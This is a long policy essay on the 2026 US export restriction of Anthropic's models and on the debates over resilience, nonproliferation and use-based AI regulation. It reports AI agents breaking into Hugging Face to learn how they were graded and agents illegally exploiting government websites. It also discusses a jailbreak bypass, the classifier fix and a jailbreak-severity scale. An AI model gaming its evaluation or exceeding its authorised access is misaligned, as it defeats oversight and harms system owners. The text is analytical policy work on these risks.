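On 26 June Lutnick allowed what he called "certain trusted partners", including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 took longer because the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve it after other agencies were satisfied, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). When Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In September he told Axios, in *Lutnick* (2026), that the company had "done what we asked".

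The technical part of the settlement was a new safety classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, though the company did not say how many. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8.

But Opus 4.8 is one of the models Anthropic had found capable of the same work. The new classifier therefore probably kept very little from attackers, while programmers got a weaker model's answer to some ordinary questions. The government mainly gained reassurance that Anthropic could fix a flaw within about two weeks of being told about it.

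Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to future models and their safeguards, and to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The proposed scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
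- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

Based on the company's own evidence, the Amazon bypass would have scored very low on the first of these. No such scale existed in June, so the two sides had no agreed threshold for taking a model offline.

### The model, the procedure and the nationality rule

The order combined a restriction on a model with a hurried procedure and a rule about nationality. Critics tend to treat these as one mistake, but they need separate judgments.

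The nationality rule is the easiest part of the order to criticise. It covered British hospitals and Anthropic's own engineers, but would have let an American criminal keep access if the company had been able to apply it as written. The government effectively dropped the rule on 26 June, when it began to admit users by organisation and included foreign staff. However, the rule does not explain the whole shutdown, because the public would have lost the same things if Lutnick had simply ordered Anthropic to suspend both models.

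Members of both parties in Congress criticized the procedure. Kessler confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one for a letter of this kind. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what standard of evidence he had used, whether other models had the same capability, and what would make him lift the controls. A regulator should be able to answer all three questions before it recalls a product, or very soon afterwards. The legal basis was doubtful too. According to Mayer Brown, the department had long held that using software remotely is not an export, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

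These faults concern how the restriction was imposed, which is a separate question from whether it was justified. Anthropic itself said in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Such a statute could still allow for emergencies, for example by letting a regulator suspend a model at once but requiring the regulator to produce its evidence within a few days.

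Restricting the model itself over a concern about one subject removed everything else that Fable 5 could do, as the argument against model-level precaution predicts. But the everyday loss was fairly small, because people lost only the difference between the newest model and the next best one. The strongest objection is that the evidence did not match the restriction. The bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, so it did not justify taking Mythos 5 away from organisations that already had it with fewer safeguards. Only the suspicions about Chinese access could justify that, and the appropriate response to those was to check the list of users.

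The case is therefore poor evidence that a government should never take a model offline. Officials shut down a model over a capability that, as far as public evidence shows, was available elsewhere. If Amazon had found a universal jailbreak that unlocked abilities no other public model had, taking Fable 5 offline for 18 days would have been much easier to defend.

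## The "AI as normal technology" case for resilience over restriction

The June order tried to keep a capability away from attackers by limiting who could use a model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should put most of their effort into making networks, hospitals and laboratories harder to harm, whatever model an attacker has. They argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They have since changed their minds about parts of it, partly because of what AI agents did in the summer of 2026.

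"AI as Normal Technology" uses the term nonproliferation for limiting how many actors can obtain a capability, through measures such as export controls, licences to build powerful models and bans on open-weight releases. It favours resilience instead, meaning the capacity of a society or system to withstand harm and recover from it.

### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They use the word to describe today's AI as a tool, to predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and to argue that people can and should stay in control of it. They reject the view that AI is like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They present their position as a worldview and a median forecast, without attaching probabilities.

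The prediction depends on distinguishing between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to adopt them. Methods can improve suddenly, but adoption is slow, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in internal tests by its maker, the health software company Epic, but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the sepsis. Even without such failures, organisations take a long time to change. Electric power had little effect on measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around the production line. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects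 to take decades as well.

If they are right, regulators will have time to notice many kinds of harm, such as a biased hiring tool that spreads from one employer to the next. The authors later acknowledged that this does not apply to attacks.

### Why they want the main defences downstream

"AI as Normal Technology" bases its argument about misuse on the claim that a capability's harmfulness depends on context, which the model often lacks. Suppose an attacker wants to get into a large company's network by deceiving one employee. The attacker searches social media, picks someone who has posted a lot of personal information, sends that person a convincing email, and uses the password that comes back. A model that writes the email receives only a request for a persuasive message, with nothing to show whether it is for phishing or marketing, because the plan that connects the steps exists only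 in the attacker's own software.

If the developer taught the model to refuse such requests, it would stop the marketers as well as the attacker, and allowing the requests would help both. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that controls on the model will either block good uses or fail against determined attackers. They also object to trying to solve this by giving the model more context, such as the user's files and search history. They argue that this would give thieves a new source of personal data and break least privilege, a basic security rule that a program should have access only to what its task requires.

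"AI as Normal Technology" would focus on defending against phishing emails rather than on stopping AI from writing them. Mail filters can catch suspicious messages, browsers can block malicious websites, operating systems can prevent unauthorised access, and employers can train their staff. Engineers developed these defences against human attackers and can adapt them to attacks that use AI. The equivalent for biological weapons is to vet people who buy the materials and screen their orders.

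The phishing example suits the argument unusually well. Huge numbers of people need persuasive emails, but very few need to know how to make a virus spread more easily, and a request for that makes much of its context clear. The developer of a hosted model can also look for patterns across an account's requests, although an attacker can split the work between several accounts or models. The argument shows that controls on a model cannot be the only defence, but how much they can contribute probably depends on the subject.

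Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training models to refuse hinders casual attackers, but they may underestimate how much this helps. Someone who can defeat a good safeguard may already have much of the skill needed for an attack, whereas a novice has the most to gain from a model's help and is more likely to give up.

### The offence-defence balance

"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that defenders need powerful models. Google has added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it breaks, and the models help Google find security problems in open-source software. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if developers made every model useless for finding such flaws, defenders would lose the tool while determined adversaries trained their own models.

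"AI as Normal Technology" would therefore judge a capability by whether it helps attackers or defenders more (the offence-defence balance), not by its offensive power alone. This is close to the distinction between hazard and risk. A model that finds a flaw in a water utility's pump program is equally hazardous whoever has it, but the risk depends on whether an engineer repairs the flaw before an intruder exploits it.

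"AI as Normal Technology" argued in 2025 that automated flaw-finding tended to favour defenders. Its precedent was older tools such as fuzzers, which had for years been finding flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools for free, but they mostly strengthened security, because defenders used them too and had better access to the systems they were testing. The paper added that restricting such capabilities would be counterproductive unless the balance changed, a condition that became important later.

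### Their objections to nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor's most practical objection is that nonproliferation is hard to enforce and becomes harder over time. Many organisations know how to build capable models, building them keeps getting cheaper, and criminals can ignore a licensing rule. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to take increasingly severe measures as more people became able to produce it. How soon it needed them, and how severe they had to be, would depend on how fast capabilities spread.

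"AI as Normal Technology" also predicts that restrictions would concentrate the market in a few companies. If thousands of products use the same model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit all of them, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers that ran Microsoft Windows. Concentration would also leave fewer researchers with the deep access to leading models that safety research needs. These drawbacks are real, but restrictions would add to a concentration that already exists because few companies can afford to build a leading system.

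The objection about single points of failure is harder to answer. A country that relies on keeping a model secret is vulnerable if someone steals the weights, an adversary trains an equivalent, or the model's refusals stop working. Better mail filters and backups would remain in place in all three cases. However, this is an argument against relying on restriction alone, and a government can restrict a model while repairing its hospitals' networks. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nonproliferation draws attention away from the sturdier defences. This claim about how governments behave could be true, but they offer little evidence for it.

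"AI as Normal Technology" uses the term "nonproliferation" more broadly than most people would. Its examples include techniques that make a model "forget" a dual-use capability, so its objection to nonproliferation covers some measures limited to one hazardous subject as well as bans on whole models. It allows for "limited exceptions" but doesn't name them.

### What resilience consists of

The legal scholars Marchant and Stevens distinguish four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution come before any harm, while liability and resilience mostly deal with harm that has happened. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with them that the approaches that come first suit AI badly, since it is difficult to identify the risks before people start using it. Resilience still requires a lot of work in advance, but that work does not depend on predicting exactly which model will do what. They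 sort the proposals into four groups:

- **Society in general:** protecting the free press, fair labour markets and other foundations of democracy.
- **Preparation:** research on risks, transparency from developers, technical expertise in government, international cooperation.
- **Direct defences:** early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, incentives for software makers and other defenders to use AI.
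- **Wide distribution:** more competition, including open-weight releases, defensive AI for many more organisations, several regulators instead of one.

"AI as Normal Technology" describes all its recommendations except wide distribution as "no regret" policies, worth adopting whatever AI turns out to be. Wide distribution would help if AI is a normal technology, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The paper cautiously recommends it anyway and calls for governments to be ready to change course. This is a weak point because nobody can take back an open-weight release. A government can stop future releases, but that will not help much if the mistake was a model already released.

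The May 2026 sequel to the essay gives more concrete examples. For computer security, Kapoor and Narayanan want experts to use AI to attack and test the systems of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, which cannot afford to do it themselves. They would also extend bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws, beyond technology companies' products. For biology, they suggest screening orders for synthetic biology products more effectively, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with a model's help, to see where the controls fail.

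The OpenAI Foundation, the charity linked to OpenAI, has similar plans. Its *Resilience in the age of AI* lists protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures, along with help for organisations that have little money for computer security. An AI company has an obvious interest in safety measures that do not restrict its models, but clean indoor air would be useful even if no terrorist ever used a chatbot.

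Resilience looks harder to achieve in biology than in computing. A software maker can send a repair to millions of machines overnight, whereas a vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and distributed, and some people will refuse it. More therefore depends on stopping attackers when they try to buy what they need. Narayanan and Kapoor say that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about such weapons is already online. They count practical know-how as a barrier, but a good enough model might partly supply it by looking at a failed experiment and suggesting what went wrong, which a web page cannot do.

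### Thompson's objection and the three marks of an extraordinary intervention

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, called the original essay one of the best and wisest things he had read about AI, then asked what would follow if it was wrong. He worried, among other things, about recursive self-improvement, in which models build better models, which then build better ones. He wrote that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses."

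His other worry was about emergent capabilities, which a model develops without its developer planning or predicting them. As Kapoor and Narayanan report his argument, every general-purpose technology brings risks that are hard to infer from earlier technologies, but AI is especially abnormal because even its developers don't know what a new model will be able to do. That would justify extraordinary regulation, including bans on selling products the government considers too dangerous.

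Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had partly anticipated this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They point out that cars and social media also had effects nobody predicted, because such effects come from complex interactions between people and technology. They count the harm that flattering chatbots have done to some users among these effects. This is true, but Thompson's concern is slightly different. Carmakers knew roughly how fast their cars could go, even if they did not foresee suburbs, whereas an AI developer can discover only after training a model that it is very good at breaking into computers.

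Their full reply was *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published later that month. Since Thompson had not defined "extraordinary", they proposed three features of an extraordinary intervention. It is precautionary, responding to expected harm rather than harm that has occurred. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that someone else misuses. And it bypasses normal government process, for instance through an emergency declaration. An intervention need not have all three features, but the more it has, the stronger its justification should be.

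The June order came weeks later and fits this description closely. No one had reported an attack that used Fable 5, the restriction applied to Anthropic and its customers, and the Commerce Secretary imposed it by letter without an interagency review. But the order relied on an existing export law, though its legal basis was doubtful, so it was not entirely outside the normal process.

The marks are useful for comparing interventions, but some of the proposals in "AI as Normal Technology" have them too. A law requiring suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA would be precautionary and would burden suppliers and scientists who have done nothing wrong. It would still be much easier to justify than the June order, because it would affect only one kind of purchase and a legislature would have debated it first. Whether a rule is precautionary seems to matter less than how many benign activities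 it interrupts and how badly.

### Uranium, dynamite and bomb recipes

Kapoor and Narayanan use nuclear weapons to show what serious nonproliferation requires. It has taken an international treaty, a permanent inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It has worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent physical bottleneck for AI. The closest is the supply of specialised chips, and they consider American export controls on chips a modest and debatable measure. Once the chips have been used to train a model, the model is a file, and copying a file is much easier than enriching uranium.

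After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a bill from Senator Dianne Feinstein would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government similarly backed down from its attempt to restrict encryption software.

Dynamite is a counterexample, as "AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges. Terrorists used it widely after its invention, and Americans came to accept a larger surveillance apparatus under the FBI. Governments also license the sale of explosives, and miners and builders have long worked under this restriction on a dual-use product. History therefore supports both sides, and the paper claims only that extraordinary powers should not be the default.

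Proponents of resilience concede that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that governments have neglected resilience, even where they and supporters of restriction agree on what to do. In the United States, resilience would require legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, all of which the federal government finds difficult. Restricting an AI company requires only an order from the executive branch, and it has the moral appeal of placing the burden on the people who created the risk.

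This affects how far regulators can rely on resilience instead of restriction. A regulator deciding whether to withhold a model this month has to consider hospital networks as they are now, and many are badly defended. Investing in better defences would have been wiser five years ago, and that is a good reason to start now, but it does not make the model any safer to release.

### Attackers do not wait for adoption

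The May essay also concedes that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. This is awkward for the thesis because defenders are mostly organisations, and a hospital that takes years to use AI in its ordinary work will probably take years to use it in security as well. The slow adoption that makes AI's economic effects gradual also gives attackers a head start.

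Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, describes a Windows XP computer still running at an airport because other software on it depends on something older than the iPhone. Meanwhile, an attacker with AI can prepare "n-day" exploits, which use publicly known flaws that many owners have yet to fix, and send them to tens of thousands of targets without needing approval from a change board or a budget for next year.

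Suppose a software maker releases a patch on a Monday. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw it fixes, and a model might help them build a working attack by Tuesday. A hospital that installs patches once a month may then be exposed for nearly four weeks. A model that was better at finding flaws would not shorten that time, because the flaw was already known. The precedent of the fuzzing tools is therefore only partly reassuring. It shows that defenders can keep up with finding flaws, but the delay is increasingly in fixing them. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), Alex Stamos and two other security leaders said that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them.

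Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a similar view. Dave Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, wrote in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so AI-enabled attacks would probably increase. But Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at a record rate since June, and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

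That is the best evidence for the resilience side, but it isn't conclusive, since attackers may have needed more time or gone unnoticed. Martin also reports that AI models from several companies reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. Ordinary security can prevent many of these intrusions. Experts quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) also think well-established controls can largely contain the danger.

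Official warnings became stronger in the following months. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that British infrastructure would face AI-powered attacks within two years, and that "tech on the cheap" had left organisations exposed. In December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* told all organisations that the progress of frontier models had changed their risk.

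The NCSC thinks attackers have the advantage, but it called for urgent investment in resilience rather than concluding that resilience had failed. In the meantime, a restriction can help if it gives defenders a head start. Anthropic was trying to provide one when it gave Mythos to selected organisations before the public. Narayanan and Kapoor call that programme important but insufficient. It limits access and also contributes to resilience, so restriction and resilience can overlap. The June order, by contrast, cut off defenders too.

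### What the authors changed in September 2026

By September, Kapoor and Narayanan had new evidence that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing models, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve at computer attacks. One reason they give is that they underplayed "jaggedness", the tendency of a model to be much better at some things than at others.

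Narayanan and Kapoor now consider it plausible that AI agents will upset the offence-defence balance in computer security. They are not certain, but they think the evidence is strong enough to call for urgent action. In 2025 they opposed restrictions in this area unless the balance changed, so by their own reasoning the case against temporary restrictions on computer-attack capabilities is now weaker.

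Kapoor and Narayanan have not drawn that conclusion themselves. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how those companies organise and govern themselves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence and say it "must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a country without good defences would be vulnerable whatever it did about the newest model.

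Thompson's objection looks somewhat stronger after these admissions. A capability improved faster than Kapoor and Narayanan had expected, in an especially dangerous field. But the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. Kapoor and Narayanan take this as support for their view that dangers will emerge gradually enough for people to respond. One series of incidents cannot establish that the next dangerous capability will come with the same warning, particularly in biology, where the first clear sign might be an outbreak.

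Other critics doubt that "normal" is the right word. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, finds significant flaws in the essay and thinks it is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The blogger finds it terrifying to acknowledge how different AI may be from normal technology, and thinks this difference makes work on governance and alignment urgent. A writer in Prospect who sympathises with the thesis worries that "normal" suggests AI behaves in ways people understand, and cites a day in May 2025 when the chatbot Grok malfunctioned in most of its answers. Narayanan (2026) himself qualified the thesis in a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, defending it as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement.

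## Proposals to regulate uses instead of models

Narayanan and Kapoor would focus mainly on protecting the targets of an attack. Other opponents of model-level rules would mainly regulate how people use models, as the IEEE Spectrum article "Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use" proposes.

Under these proposals, lawmakers first sort uses by how much is at stake. They place duties on the deployer, the company or agency that puts a model to a high-stakes use, and mostly leave low-stakes uses alone. If someone uses a model to commit fraud, prosecutors charge that person under the same law as any other fraudster.

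### One model, three uses

Suppose a developer trains a single model and sells access to anyone who will pay. A use-based regime would hardly regulate a user asking it which film to watch, because a bad answer only wastes an evening. If the same user has the model write a libel and then publishes it, the victim can sue, as with any other libel.

From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law, SB 26-189, will cover an employer's use of a general-purpose model to rank job applicants if the ranking makes a real difference to who gets the job. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the employer must give notice that it uses such a tool. When it turns someone down, it must describe the decision in plain language, including the tool's part in it, and explain how the applicant can correct wrong personal data. The applicant cannot demand a correction of the score itself.

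An electricity company connects the model to the software that balances supply and demand across a region. This use has no applicant to notify, but a mistake could black out a city. A regulator might want the company to test the model on a simulated grid first, keep engineers on hand who can override it, and report every failure. The EU's AI Act can work this way. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* explains that a system built on a general-purpose model may fall into the Act's high-risk class because of its purpose. Colorado's law would not help, because the fields listed in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* include jobs, housing, insurance and health care, but not the power supply. A state's use-based law can therefore leave out the most dangerous of these three uses.

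The weights are identical in all three cases, so a single rule on them would probably be too strict for the film or too loose for the grid. A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that tests before release cannot cover every tool a system might use, since some do not exist yet. It recommends checking systems continually in real use, much as governments oversee driving and medicine.

### Why rules on models may be shallow

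*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why one rule could cover many older AI systems. Tools that score job applicants, score borrowers or screen tenants all help someone make a decision about a person. They raise the same worries about fairness and explanation, so a legislature can deal with them together.

The uses of a general-purpose model have no common purpose. Parents may worry about whether its stories suit children, lawyers about invented facts in its drafts, and programmers about security holes in its code. These uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. Wang and colleagues conclude that rules based on those properties tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

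General-purpose models are also harder to test. A regulator can check an X-ray model against old scans, but a general-purpose model has no single task to test, and its behaviour changes when a customer trains it further or writes different instructions. Wang and colleagues apply this argument to SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. They object, in effect, that such an assessment would measure hazard rather than risk.

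Companies can also avoid a rule that targets a specific technology. After the EU regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be just as risky. Similarly, an AI developer could train a model just below a rule's computing threshold.

These arguments work well against using computing power as a stand-in for every harm AI might do. They are weaker against a test for one dangerous capability. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can find exploitable flaws in software does not need to know what it would do in a hiring office. Wang and colleagues leave room for this. They would accept rules on the technology itself where three conditions hold:

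1. Rules on conduct and effects are demonstrably impractical.
2. The harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
3. The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

They name catastrophic harm, including help with biological weapons, as a possible case. Their argument therefore does not settle the dispute over the most dangerous models.

Governor Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 also support two different approaches. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to shut down models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions"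 of a large system, which is an argument for regulating uses. But he also complained that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, which is an argument for regulating more models. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, replied in his newsletter, thezvi, that it did not restrict functions, because customers could use a model for anything once its developer could safely release it. He has a point, because a use-based law requires customers to do the paperwork.

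Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would benefit from lighter rules on them, makes the commercial case for regulating uses. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) writes for the firm that American law never regulated the protocols underlying the web and email, only what people did with them. Like Jeremy Howard, he argues that start-ups could not afford the lawyers that large companies can. However, Mowshowitz describes SB 1047's main duties as applying to developers who spent $100 million on a model, and such developers could presumably afford lawyers. Colorado's use-based law has no exemption for small organisations and also covers nonprofits.

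Perault thinks existing law already forbids most harmful conduct, though he concedes that prosecutors may need training to enforce it. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) disagree in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, where they compare relying on old laws to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. They want Congress to create a new expert agency.

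Model-level rules also raise a constitutional question in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing regime should include free-speech protections anyway.

### Criminals do not comply with deployment duties

An employer may well follow the Colorado law and send out the notices, but a ransomware gang will ignore such rules. The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024) criticised a proposal, which it attributed to companies such as NVIDIA and IBM, to have airline regulators oversee AI in airlines and medical regulators oversee AI in medicine. It argued that this would fail to deal with misuse across many fields, and it argued for a central regulator instead.

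Defenders of use-based rules can reply that the law can act against criminals without their cooperation, through the people they have to deal with. Wang and colleagues describe a biological attack as a chain that runs from an intention and an idea, through genetic data and a live pathogen, to testing and release. Besides the order screening that Narayanan and Kapoor want, governments can license researchers and secure laboratories at points in this chain. Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators ask which of these barriers AI weakens. A model might combine several steps into one, suggest ingredients that nobody controls, or save the attacker time.

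This reply is fairly strong where an attacker needs materials or a laboratory. It is weaker for computer attacks, which may need little more than a laptop and an internet connection. The developer of a hosted model is one of the few parties such an attacker has to deal with, and the model's refusals affect people who would ignore any legal duty on deployment. A rule requiring those refusals regulates the model or the product, so a strict use-based regime would give up one of the better ways of stopping criminals.

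### Punishment comes too late for a catastrophe

A court can make an employer compensate applicants it treated unfairly, but compensation would not undo a pandemic, and an attacker who is dead or working for a foreign government has little to fear from a court.

Use-level rules can apply before harm occurs, though. The electricity company would test the model before connecting it to the grid, and criminal law already covers attempts and conspiracies, so police can arrest people who are planning an attack if they find out in time. AI may make such plans harder to detect, because someone who can ask a model for help needs fewer accomplices, and police often learn of plans through accomplices.

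Jeremie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some extreme risks "irreducibly, come from the model". According to openparliament.ca, he compared policing one use after another to a losing game of whac-a-mole. His argument applies to harms that no user intends and to deliberate attacks whose damage would be too large to repair afterwards. Wang and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, accept that remedies after the fact may be inadequate for catastrophic or irreversible harm.

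### Deployers cannot inspect or repair the model

If the employer discovers that the model ranks women below equally qualified men, the employer can stop using the model or adjust the results. But an employer that rents access through an API cannot see what causes the bias or change the weights. Engler (2022) pointed out in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* that API customers also pay for each use, which discourages them from testing a model thoroughly.

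Engler proposed that developers who sell models for high-risk purposes, such as hiring or medicine, should have to hand over the model itself, with documentation of its data and training. The deployer could then examine it, alter it and take full responsibility. He admitted that this would do nothing to prevent malicious use and would probably make it slightly worse. That drawback has grown since 2022. If every hospital that wanted a frontier model held its own copy of the weights, thieves would have many more places to steal them from.

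According to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), Colorado chose a milder approach in which developers must tell deployers about a tool's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. If the tool leads to unlawful discrimination, developer and deployer share liability according to fault, but the developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended.

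Courts may find it hard to divide fault between a model's developer and a customer that modifies the model. American product law usually holds the supplier of a component liable only if the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product. Wang and colleagues think this rule fits general-purpose models badly, because a customer who trains a model further changes the component itself. A court would have to work out which company's changes led to the harm, which would make lawsuits longer and more expensive.

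Another reply is that developers cannot fully guarantee a model's behaviour either. *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* (Dhar and Sedoc, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure in October that some of its agents had illegally exploited flaws in government websites. Dhar and Sedoc conclude that rules should govern how people use such systems and the consequences of that use. They built a system for valuing companies in which each AI agent has a simple task, such as turning growth and profit forecasts into a share price. A deployer can check steps like these without seeing inside the model. This approach seems to suit company valuation, but it helps less with tasks that nobody on the deployer's staff could check.

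In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) considers managing risk in the industries that use AI just as important as managing it in frontier models. She thinks developers cannot be expected to manage the risk alone. The inspection problem suggests that deployers cannot manage it alone either.

### Does policing use require surveillance?

Mowshowitz thinks use-based rules would lead to more government intrusion than rules on models, even though some people favour them because they want a small government. A few developers build frontier models, while hundreds of millions of people use them. He argued in May 2024 that to regulate use, the government would have to check what everybody was doing, and "the natural end result is universal surveillance". If it regulated the technology instead, the developer could deal with the rules and everyone else would be free.

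The policy writer Dean Ball quoted and answered this argument in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. He distinguished rules on particular uses of AI, such as in classrooms or insurance, from rules on conduct, which apply whether or not anyone used AI. He favours rules on conduct. Murder and fraud are already illegal, and lawmakers can update those laws if AI makes new crimes possible.

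Ball's example was the EU's ban on using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in school, which has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. On the day he was writing, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that guessed how a researcher felt from his face. Ball asked whether ChatGPT was now illegal in European schools, even though a teacher may lawfully make the same guess about a pupil. A law on conduct would allow the guess but could punish a school that mistreated pupils because of it.

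Sam Hammond, the policy analyst whose remark had started the exchange, replied in the comments that Ball had proved his point about the EU. He agreed that conduct-based law would be better than the EU's approach. But he said this had little bearing on the case for using computing thresholds to decide which frontier labs need oversight.

Ball's distinction answers the objection about universal paperwork, but ordinary criminal law avoids mass surveillance partly by waiting until there is a victim or a suspect. A government that wants to use criminal law to prevent a first catastrophic attack has to watch people more closely or accept that it may act too late.

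However, Mowshowitz overstates the freedom that model-level rules would bring. A developer that has to keep a hosted model from helping attackers will probably screen everyone's requests with a safety classifier, and trusted access requires checking users' identities. This is surveillance too, although a company does it and it covers only what people ask the model.

After the SB 1047 veto, Ball himself warned about use-based rules. Mowshowitz quotes his complaint that an executive order from Newsom already required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI. By June 2025 Ball had gone further, arguing with Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that rules on models and rules on uses might both miss the most distinctive risks of frontier AI. They proposed regulating the large developers as companies.

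### How a weak rule on use can reduce safety

A rule on deployers can also change what developers do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with game theory. Their game has a regulator, a generalist who builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist who adapts it for a particular field. In the simplest version safety is a single number, and the game goes as follows:

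1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The generalist and the specialist agree how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist raises the model's safety from zero to β₀, or drops out.
4. The specialist raises it further, to β₁, or drops out.
5. The product earns revenue in proportion to β₁. If either player dropped out, both get nothing.

Each player's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. If δ is the generalist's share of the revenue, r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the two players' costs, the payoffs are:

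- Generalist: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Set r, c₀ and c₁ to 1 and, for simplicity, split the revenue equally. The results under three sets of rules are:

| Minimum safety | β₀ | Final safety β₁ | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

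Without rules, the generalist and the specialist each add 0.25 to the product's safety. When the regulator requires 0.49 from the specialist alone, the generalist can stop spending on safety because the specialist has to make up the difference. The specialist barely breaks even but still prefers that to dropping out. The product's total safety therefore falls slightly, from 0.5 to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues let the players bargain over the split, and safety in their version also falls to 0.49.

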